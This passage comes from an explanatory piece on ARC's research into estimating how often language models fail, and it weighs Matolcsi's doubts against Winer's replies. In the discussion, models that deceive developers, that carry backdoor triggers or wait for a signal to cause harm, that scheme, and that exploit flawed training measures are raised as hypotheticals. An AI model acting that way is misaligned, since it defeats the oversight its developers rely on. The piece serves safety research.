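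Winer thinks it is acceptable to learn the distribution of real users' inputs from samples. On this view, only the model needs a mechanistic analysis, because training may have shaped it to fool its developers, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. Winer makes an exception for poisoned data. An attacker with a backdoor key calls for another exception, because the attacker chooses inputs to exploit the model.

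### Doubts about whether it can work

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can estimate such probabilities for a real language model. One of his examples is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random English words, writes at least a hundred words that end in a death threat. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities.

Even a complete understanding of the model might not be enough to estimate how often it fails. Suppose it fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure rate is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 1 in 5,000, or 25 million times higher. The failure rate depends on what people write, and it may not be possible to learn that from the weights.

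According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model, or the training process, "knows", and need not be accurate in absolute terms. A model waiting for a signal to cause harm must have some expectation of seeing that signal, and the estimator should have the same information. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still could not explain what it means for a training process to know the probability of a particular hundred-word answer. If the goal is to extract a probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, he thinks this is the older problem of getting a model to reveal what it believes, and that passing distributions through layers does not help with it.

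He is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, since they only need to fall as the model becomes safer. But the estimates would have to be very reliable, because training against a flawed measure can teach a model to exploit the flaws.

ARC itself has directed readers to Matolcsi's essays, though Winer says that much of what is now central to the research came after them. Matolcsi complained that ARC's method for language models did worse than importance sampling. The later results on random networks show a clear gain over plain sampling, but only for untrained networks. Winer concedes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the step that hidden triggers depend on, which is finding structure and turning it into an explanation. Winer says that continued failure to find such an example would be "a huge red flag".
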